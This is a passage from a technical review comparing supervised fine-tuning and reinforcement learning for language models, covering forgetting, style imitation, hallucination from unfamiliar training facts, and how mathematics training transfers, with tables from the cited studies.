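| General instructions, with its own answers, using cross-entropy loss | −4.0 | 82% | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| General instructions, with its own answers, matching all probabilities | −2.6 | 85% | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Rehearsal cut the average decline from 28.1 points to 2.4 with no loss in learning the new facts. It worked best on general requests from a user, where the damage occurred. Holding the model to its original predictions on the factual answers did little, because training was meant to change those answers.

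The version with cross-entropy loss did nearly as well as the full method. This version is SFT with extra reference answers, so most of the damage came from what the training data left out rather than from the form of the loss.

Changes in answer length explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that rehearsed a dataset's answers kept their original answer length on MATH-500 but still lost 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for models trained with the full method. Rehearsing a model's own answers seems to preserve more than answer length, perhaps including the model's usual way of setting out a solution.

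The benchmarks resemble the rehearsed instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether rehearsal would protect abilities the instructions didn't cover, such as handling very long documents. The experiment also used only small models and short training runs of 300 updates.

### Effects by type of change

| What changed between training and test | Typical effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with no clear change at 8 billion | Choi |
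| Wording of a fixed template | Fine-tuned models beat the originals on every wording, though small ones varied more than large ones | Baldelli and colleagues |
| Answer format, after training on multiple choice only | Multiple-choice accuracy rose, but the share of questions solved in all four formats didn't | Liu and colleagues |
| Answer format, after training on all four formats | The share of questions solved in all four formats rose from 12.1% to 19.6% | Liu and colleagues |
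| Training template replaced by a plain-English instruction | Large losses early in pretraining, little difference by the end | Sun and Dredze |
| Classification replaced by writing tasks | Scores fell by 61.4% relative to the base models | Sun and Dredze |
| Short factual questions replaced by general requests | Written benchmarks fell by 35 points on average, or about 3 or less with rehearsal of the model's own answers, while MMLU barely moved | Shi and colleagues |

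## Does copying better answers transfer knowledge or only style?

Fine-tuned models readily pick up the form of their training answers, as the one-line letter about voting showed. When a stronger model writes those answers, copying their form can make a weak model look much better than it is. How much knowledge the weaker model gains along with the style depends largely on what the answers cover and what it already knew.

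### Models that sounded like ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, checked this by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 or 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

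About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the 13B imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. More imitation data made the answers look more like ChatGPT's:

| How the answers compare with ChatGPT's | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 80M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
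| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The results for accuracy were different. The next table gives the percentage of factual questions answered correctly on Natural Questions, and a score for news summaries based on how many words they share with a reference summary. For the first test, the targeted data was about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers. For the second, it was ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages.

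| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Conversations | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Imitating conversations made both models worse at factual questions, while targeted imitation brought the 13B model's score most of the way to ChatGPT's. The 6,000 targeted examples are unlikely to have contained many of the test answers, so they probably helped the model use facts it already had. Format may also explain some of the loss after training on conversations, since a chatty reply can fail a test that requires a short answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a similar conflict between conversational training and the test format.

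Broad imitation didn't improve scores on exam questions, programming or school mathematics either, but using a larger base model did. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

### When the answers include the working

Since then, imitation has produced large gains in fields where reference answers show long reasoning. In experiments from *Unearthing Gems from Stones* and Thinking Machines, for example, SFT on worked solutions brought fairly small models above 50% on the 2024 AIME. Each AIME problem has one numerical answer, so a model can't reach these scores by copying a confident tone.

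These results narrow Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion more than they contradict it. Training on worked solutions is targeted imitation, which had already succeeded in 2023, and each solution demonstrates a method as well as an answer. The newer base models had probably also learned far more mathematics than LLaMA had. A weak model may still copy the length of a stronger model's reasoning without its accuracy.

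### How a correct answer could teach guessing

Factual questions raise a different problem. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described it in a 2023 talk, using the example of a training set that includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, The Decoder reports. If the model learned the answer, "Solo", in pretraining, SFT trains it to state facts it has learned. If it didn't, SFT trains it to answer confidently when it lacks the information. The person writing the reference answer doesn't know which case applies.

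Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a more general version of the argument. Write $h$ for information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. The demonstrator's answers follow $p(y \mid x, h)$, but the model sees only the prompt $x$, so the loss is lowest when

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, h).$$

This is the same as guessing $h$ and then answering as confidently as someone who knows it. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three film titles, and every demonstrator knows the right one. The best imitation gives the three titles at those rates and never gives "I don't know" as an answer, because no demonstrator did.

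In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) applied the argument to copying ChatGPT. He argued that a weaker model would learn to make up facts when ChatGPT's answers relied on knowledge it lacked, and might also learn to decline questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT couldn't. He concluded that developers must use RL, which penalises made-up answers because most of them are wrong. Schulman gave SFT a larger role, holding that it can teach a model how to express uncertainty but that RL is needed to teach it when to do so.

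Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that SFT normally changes all of a model's parameters, so the model might learn the new fact, as it would in pretraining. The other was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the RL models. That study measured hallucination on tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt, so it has little bearing on questions a model must answer from memory.

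### What models do with unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on Llama 2 7B. They first measured how familiar each question was to the base model. For trivia questions, they put a few examples in the prompt, sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones.

They hypothesized that a model can lower its loss on unfamiliar training questions by learning which kinds of answer tend to go with them, and that it then gives the same kinds of answer to unfamiliar new questions. In one multiple-choice test, the correct options for the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C, and the model's predictions on unfamiliar new questions moved towards half B and half C. When all four letters were equally common in training, its predictions moved towards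 a quarter each.

For trivia, the researchers compared three sets of reference answers:

| Reference answers in training | Response to unfamiliar new questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Increasingly, wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | Increasingly, "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned at random | "I don't know" about as often as for familiar questions |

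The first row matches Schulman's prediction. The second row shows that SFT can also teach a model when to admit ignorance, which weakens Goldberg's claim that RL is essential. But the researchers had to find out what the base model knew before they could write the right reference answers.

RL alone didn't prevent guessing. When a correct answer earned 2 points and either a wrong answer or "I don't know" lost 3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0 instead, it increasingly declined to answer. Under the second scheme, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 3(1-p)$ points on average, so guessing scores better than declining only if $p$ is above 60%.

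### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks may also make it worse at using the facts it has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions about people, places and works by how well Google's PaLM 2-S could answer them before fine-tuning. They asked each question with ten sets of examples in the prompt, taking the most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct.

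They then trained separate models on equal numbers of facts from each category. The table shows accuracy on new questions at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the data, by which point the models had learned every training answer.

| How often the model's most probable answer was right before training | All questions, best point | All questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
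|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Never, but some random samples were right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never, and no random sample was right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training on unknown facts until the model had memorised them nearly halved its accuracy on facts it had known well. The harm came late in training, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Stopping at the best point avoided most of the harm.

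Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4 points. The measured drop was from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after full training.

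Replacing the unknown answers in this mixture with "I don't know" made the model more cautious. At the best point in training, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but right answers fell too, from 43% to about 36%. Sorting the facts also took a lot of compute, at 170 model runs per question.

The study used only one model and short answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, peaked at 93% accuracy on known facts outside the training set, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned 8,000 new facts. When the training data contained no new facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

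In the follow-up, Kaplan and colleagues question whether learned guessing explains this loss. They taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes as names. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had city-like names, but by no more than 4 when they had codes. In tests with 10,000 facts, mixing pieces of code into the names gave losses in between.

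They explain the difference by interference. In a simplified model of memory, each place has an internal vector $k$ and each answer has an output vector $u$. Learning that a new place has answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes "Greece" a likelier answer for Milan, because the two places have similar vectors. Similarity plays the same part here as in Ren and Sutherland's account of the 4 and the 9.

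Interference also fits Gekhman and colleagues' earlier finding that unknown facts did less than half as much harm when the models were tested on kinds of fact absent from training, such as who founded an organisation. But the follow-up measured only how many known facts the models lost, not how they responded to questions they had never been able to answer, so the tests by Kang and colleagues remain the better evidence that SFT teaches guessing.

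A model can learn the form of an answer without learning the facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only a model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, it learned to answer in the right format but picked up only 1% of the new facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew stayed at 93%. When they penalized the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, it learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points of accuracy on old ones.

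The damage was also smaller with ordinary training data. After SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with model-written answers, accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%.

### Answers assembled from the training data

Some false statements seem to come from the fine-tuning data. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024), four experts read fine-tuned models' answers and marked phrases that were false or didn't help answer the question. About 72% of those phrases also appeared in the tuning data, often in examples on related subjects.

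One model, asked for the longest and shortest words in English, answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". Its training data included an answer about Spokane, which is nicknamed Hooptown U.S.A. and hosts the world's largest basketball tournament, and another answer that mentioned the smallest atom. But the 72% figure is hard to interpret by itself, because many phrases in correct answers probably appear in the tuning data too.

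Ghosh and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters with the same loss. LoRA mostly changed how sentences began and left the rest close to what the base model would have written. Llama 2 models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual answers than fully fine-tuned ones trained on 326,000. But in experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, where training continued until the models had learned the new facts, models trained with LoRA forgot old facts almost as much as fully fine-tuned ones did.

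Copying the length of an answer can also cause errors. LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, contains long, expert answers. Models trained on it often began correctly, then ran out of knowledge and invented details to fill the space. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the answers and trained a second model on the result. In about half of the comparisons, human evaluators found that the model trained on the original answers had made something up and the second had not. But the evaluators' five categories didn't include the opposite case, so the study probably exaggerates the benefit of shortening the answers.

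### More than style

LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023) also proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style for talking to users. If so, fine-tuning should need only a small number of examples.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that a small number of examples taught most of the style, but reasoning kept improving with more. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. On school mathematics and multi-step questions, most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $P \propto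 D^{1/b}$, where $b$ depends on the model and task, though this trend cannot continue past 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had, so better scores don't prove that SFT created a new ability. Gekhman and colleagues show that learning to use existing knowledge can matter a great deal even for simple facts. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right raised its accuracy on similar facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. Style doesn't explain the difference, because both training sets had the same format.

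SFT can also add facts that a model can use. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote 100 questions about news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining and fine-tuned the model on the answers. They then asked questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Accuracy on these rose from 12% to 37%, and from 27% to 55% for a version first trained on multi-step questions. That version reached 71% when the prompt stated the event.

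### Judges that reward the form

The crowd workers may have overrated ChatGPT's imitators because people who write confident, well-organised answers usually know the subject. One imitator explained the difference between two RL algorithms with an overview, a numbered list and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was wrong, and readers would need to know the subject to notice.

Models that act as judges have the same weakness. GPT-4's ratings of the imitators followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Raghavendra and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's chat-style answers and the other on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The chat-style model solved 14.7% of new mathematics problems and the other solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the chat-style model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the more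 accurate model's in 0.24%. On multi-step factual questions, however, it preferred the more accurate model's answers by 57% to 20%.

A judge's mistakes can then enter RL. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to score biographies and plot summaries for accuracy. One learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which contain facts that Llama 2 doesn't know, and it greatly overrated unfamiliar claims. The other learned from Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims are usually false, and it didn't. The table shows the share of statements that were true after each kind of training:

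| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The most accurate models produced at least as many true statements as the SFT models and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model invented a yellow dog called Sam and an owner called Jimmy. After RL with the better reward model, it wrote one short sentence that mentioned puppets but wrongly called the show a series of short films.

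## Does the fault lie in the objective or in the data?

Researchers disagree about why SFT can generalise poorly. Some blame the loss, which rewards only copying. Others blame the reference answers, or the way developers train on them, and argue that the same loss works much better with other data.

Much of the evidence comes from training a model on mathematics problems and testing it on other subjects. Programs can check mathematical answers, so researchers can apply SFT and RL to the same problems and compare what carries over.

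### Lost abilities after training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Gains transferred to other subjects more reliably in the RL-trained models than in the SFT-trained ones. The models differed in many ways besides their training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base.

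For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. For RL, the model being trained wrote its own solutions and received a reward for each right answer.

| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average of four tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
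| – ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| – LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Non-reasoning tasks, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| – IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| – HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The paper gives RL's average on other reasoning as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.

Almost all of SFT's gain on other reasoning tests came from the planning test. On the remaining three, the SFT model averaged 37.5, compared with 36.6 for the base model and 46.2 for the RL model. On the non-reasoning tasks, the SFT model scored less than half as high as the base model.

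The HaluEval score probably exaggerates that loss. In its usual form, the test requires a yes-or-no verdict, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program couldn't find a verdict in most answers. But the average score on the other three non-reasoning tests also fell, from 49.0 to 27.4.

Huan and colleagues attribute the losses to SFT moving the model further from its original state. After SFT, the model's token probabilities differed more from the base model's than they did after RL. Its hidden states also shifted more on mathematics, by 19.2 on the paper's measure compared with 8.5 after RL. But the shift in hidden states doesn't explain the largest loss, which was on non-reasoning tasks. There the shifts were nearly equal, at 38.2 after SFT and 36.9 after RL, even though the scores were 32 points apart.

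### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make a more precise claim about distance. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, they measure how far training has moved it by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task. They argue that this distance predicts how much the model forgets about everything else.

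They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, training dozens of models with different settings, and tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. When RL and SFT models were equally good at the new task, the RL models kept more of their old abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

To study the cause, they trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "0" a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits 0.3 between them. Two trained versions might respond as follows:

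| Label | Original network | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| "0" | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Any odd digit | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Distance from original** | **0** | **0.32** | **1.16** |

Both versions are right 95% of the time, but B has moved more than three times as far. RL reinforces labels that the network already tends to produce, so it usually leads to something like A, while SFT leads to whichever version matches the training labels.

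In this experiment, distance explained 96% of the variation in how well the networks retained an earlier task, recognising clothes. For the language models, it explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link in its language-model experiments, where the correlation was 0.52 and a larger distance didn't always mean more forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which labels would make the digit network fully accurate with the least movement. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* likewise found that SFT on text produced by RL caused less forgetting.

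The SFT loss was the same in all these runs, so it can't be the whole cause of forgetting. RL adds a way to find answers that are both correct and close to what the model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the ideal answers for digits, but nobody can do that for a language model.

Another experiment tested whether RL's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers or from making wrong answers less likely. A simple form of RL that only reinforced right answers still changed the model less than SFT did, which suggests that the advantage comes from training on the model's own answers.

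### Deciding when to revise an answer

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the decision-sampling hypothesis, attribute the fault to what SFT teaches a model to do with its own answers. They divide reasoning into sampling an answer and deciding whether to keep it or try again. They think SFT mainly improves sampling, while RL improves both.

Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $c$ the chance that the model keeps a right answer and $w$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If these stay the same from one attempt to the next, the model's final accuracy is

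$$\frac{s\,c}{1 - s(1-c) - (1-s)\,w}.$$

A model that gets 20% of attempts right and never rejects an answer scores 20%. If it keeps every right answer and rejects half of its wrong ones, it scores 33%.

To test the hypothesis, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit ones. The SFT examples included checks and corrections. They then tested the models on three-digit numbers multiplied by numbers of various lengths, with 100 problems at each length:

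| Digits in second number | Before training | SFT with corrections | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 92% | 91% |
| 5 | 5% | 94% | 92% |
| 6 | 1% | 49% | 90% |
| 7 | 4% | 4% | 72% |
| 8 | 3% | 1% | 53% |
| 9 | 1% | 0% | 34% |

Even on the longer problems, the RL model rejected about 40% to 60% of its wrong answers. The SFT model rejected almost none, and usually repeated its first answer after appearing to check it.

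The hypothesis explains only part of this gap. An SFT model that scores zero on nine-digit numbers must get nearly all of its first attempts wrong, while the RL model got somewhat under 20% of its own right. RL therefore also improved sampling on unfamiliar problems.

The theoretical explanation is less convincing than the measurements. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attempt contains hundreds of tokens and a decision only a few, so SFT gives the decision too little weight. But in RL, too, the decision contributes only a few terms to the log-probability of the whole response. A more important difference may be that when the model keeps a wrong answer, RL lowers the probability of that decision.

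They also cite *First Try Matters* (2025), in which Kang, Deng and colleagues varied how often the reasoning in their SFT examples corrected a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B turned a wrong answer into a right one 5.0% of the time when trained on examples with no corrections, and 5.3% of the time when every example contained a correction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 4.1% to 3.6%.

This is good evidence that adding more corrections isn't enough. But the data could still be at fault, because correcting another writer's mistakes differs from correcting one's own. An SFT model may need examples that start from its own errors, as in DAgger.

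### A different loss on the same data

Changing the loss while keeping the data fixed tests the objective more directly. Wu and colleagues did this with their reweighted loss, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model assigns to that token.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.68% on the 2024 AIME before fine-tuning. Ordinary SFT lowered its score to 2.48%, while fine-tuning with the reweighted loss raised it to 8.56%. The two fine-tuned models differed only in their loss, so the loss evidently matters.

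The differences are small in absolute terms. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the scores correspond to about 2.0, 0.7 and 2.6 problems solved. The scores also measure mathematics, the subject of the training data, so they don't measure transfer to other subjects.

The reweighted loss may work partly by filtering the data. If the model gives a reference token a probability of 0.01, that token keeps only 1% of its usual influence. Such low-probability tokens include useful new ideas, but also mistakes and places where a solution skips a step. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* describes the data in Wu's experiments as uneven in quality, and a filter should help most with such data. The result shows that a different loss can limit the harm from poor data, but not that ordinary SFT would fail on good data.

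### When longer training helps

The same paper makes the most detailed case that earlier studies blamed the loss for problems with training. Its researchers started from the same base model as Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base, and the same teacher, Qwen3-32B. They collected 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning and correct final answers, then trained on them for eight passes instead of one or two. The table shows averages over three runs, with 80 updates to a pass:

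| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Average length of IFEval responses (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 3,700 |
| 20 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 40.8% | 35.6% | 28,300 |
| 80 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 71.5% | 58.2% | 8,900 |
| 160 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 72.8% | 61.7% | 6,900 |
| 640 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 74.2% | 68.4% | 3,800 |

Scores on all three tests outside mathematics fell sharply at first but ended higher than they started. With a lower learning rate, the IFEval score was 40.5% after one pass through the data and 41.6% after two, close to the 42.3% that Huan and colleagues reported. They may have stopped training their SFT model before its scores recovered.

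After 20 updates, IFEval responses averaged 28,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many must have hit the limit before finishing. This suggests that the model had learned to write long reasoning before it learned to finish. A low score at that point is weak evidence of which abilities the model has lost.

Training repeatedly on the same examples helped more than training on new ones. With the same number and size of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, while one pass over 20,000 led to 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes.

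Longer training doesn't always help, though. In the card game that Jin and colleagues studied, the rule never varied in training, and longer training lowered accuracy when the rule changed.

### The same loss on different data

The researchers also compared four sets of about 20,000 examples, using the same loss and training schedule. The first set contained mathematics problems with long reasoning followed by short written solutions. The second kept the problems and solutions but removed the reasoning. The third, NuminaMath, had the same problems with solutions written by people, which were often brief and missing steps. The fourth used long reasoning by Qwen3-32B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

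These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Verified long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
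| Countdown | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the base model's GPQA-Diamond score as 41.8%, which would make the gains on that test slightly larger.

Training on NuminaMath lowered every score, while training on verified reasoning raised them all. A researcher who used only NuminaMath might reasonably conclude that SFT doesn't transfer. The length of NuminaMath's solutions can't alone explain the lower scores, because other short solutions to the same questions raised every score. But people wrote one set of short solutions and a model wrote the other, so the sets differ in style as well as quality.

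The Countdown result is more surprising because practising the game improved performance in science and programming, even though it contains neither. The improvement probably came from a way of working that carried over, such as trying an approach, checking the result and going back when it fails.

The same data helped weaker models much less. After training on verified reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, although its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. Its GPQA-Diamond responses still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the length limit.

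Model size alone doesn't decide the outcome. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started out weaker at mathematics, and Countdown raised its MATH-500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Good data therefore helps only if the base model has enough knowledge to use it. Verified reasoning also reduced safety, as the next section describes.

In one comparison using the same questions, SFT did better than RL on all five reasoning tests, scoring 66.0% on the 2024 AIME against 19.7% for the better of two RL runs. That RL baseline looks weak, since Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with RL from the same base model, though on different problems. SFT also had a stronger teacher's solutions to copy, and the two methods used different amounts of computation. The researchers who ran the comparison warn against reading the result as a general ranking.

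### As many answers as RL

Hou and colleagues argue that most comparisons give SFT too little data. In RL, a model may write eight answers for each problem, while an SFT data set usually has only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores on 12 tests outside mathematics.

At first, the SFT data had one correct answer per problem. Some came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been trained with RL on these problems.

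| Training | Average of 12 tests | Average without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on a mixture, 70% from the RL-trained model | 40.1 | 44.5 |

Two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for much of the deficit that makes SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers seem to have hardly transferred. The model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on MMLU-Pro+. Random guessing would give about 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

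The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most responses. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro in this study but 34.8% in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, where the prompt specified how to present the chosen letter. After fine-tuning, the score fell as the share of training data from Qwen3-14B rose, from 21.3% with a 30% share to 3.8% with 50% and 0.7% with 70%. It seems that the model either picked up Qwen3-14B's way of presenting answers or tended to run out of space before answering. We would have to read the responses to tell which.

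Leaving out both tests cuts RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the mixture from 3.7 to about a quarter of a point. This may favour SFT too much, since it also removes any real improvement in reasoning that RL produced on those tests. A model that can't present its answer as required has still failed, but that failure is more like the one-line answers in InstructReplay than a loss of knowledge.

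RL's transfer was also uneven. Four of the 12 tests, including the two MMLU-Pro tests, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of its gain over the base model. RL barely changed the scores on several others.

Next, Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct answers to each problem as the model had produced during RL, 39,623 in total. This brought SFT's performance to slightly below RL's. They then added 98,641 answers with wrong final results, so that SFT had about 138,000 answers, as many as RL. The loss treated correct and incorrect answers alike.

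| Training on about 138,000 answers | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the RL-trained model | 44.4 |

Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, not counting variation from retraining. The mixture's lead over RL could be chance, but SFT clearly closed the gap. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-8B-Base, where RL scored 42.5, SFT on the RL-trained model's answers scored 42.1, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 39.7.

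More data alone didn't close the gap, as SFT on Qwen2.5-7B with 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B was still 7.1 points behind RL. Part of that difference may again be due to format, which can't be ruled out because Hou and colleagues don't give the separate test scores for these runs.

The researchers suggest that more answers per problem help by showing more ways to solve it. They used another model to sort the solutions into 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. One answer per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and eight answers per problem covered 132. When the researchers removed the rarest methods from the training data, the resulting model used those methods less often on MMLU-Pro and gave 40 correct answers with them instead of 108. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of answers also gave worse results than training on the full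 set with the same amount of computation.

The paper's theoretical results are less favourable to SFT than its headline. In a simplified one-layer transformer, Hou and colleagues prove that SFT can handle new problems that need methods common in its data, but that its accuracy is at most 50% on problems that need very rare ones. RL learns all the correct methods equally, whatever the data contain. The difference comes from the objectives, because SFT copies how often each method appears, while a reward for correctness gives rare and common methods equal credit. In practice, more data can make up for this by including enough examples of the rare methods.

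### Where the judgement came from

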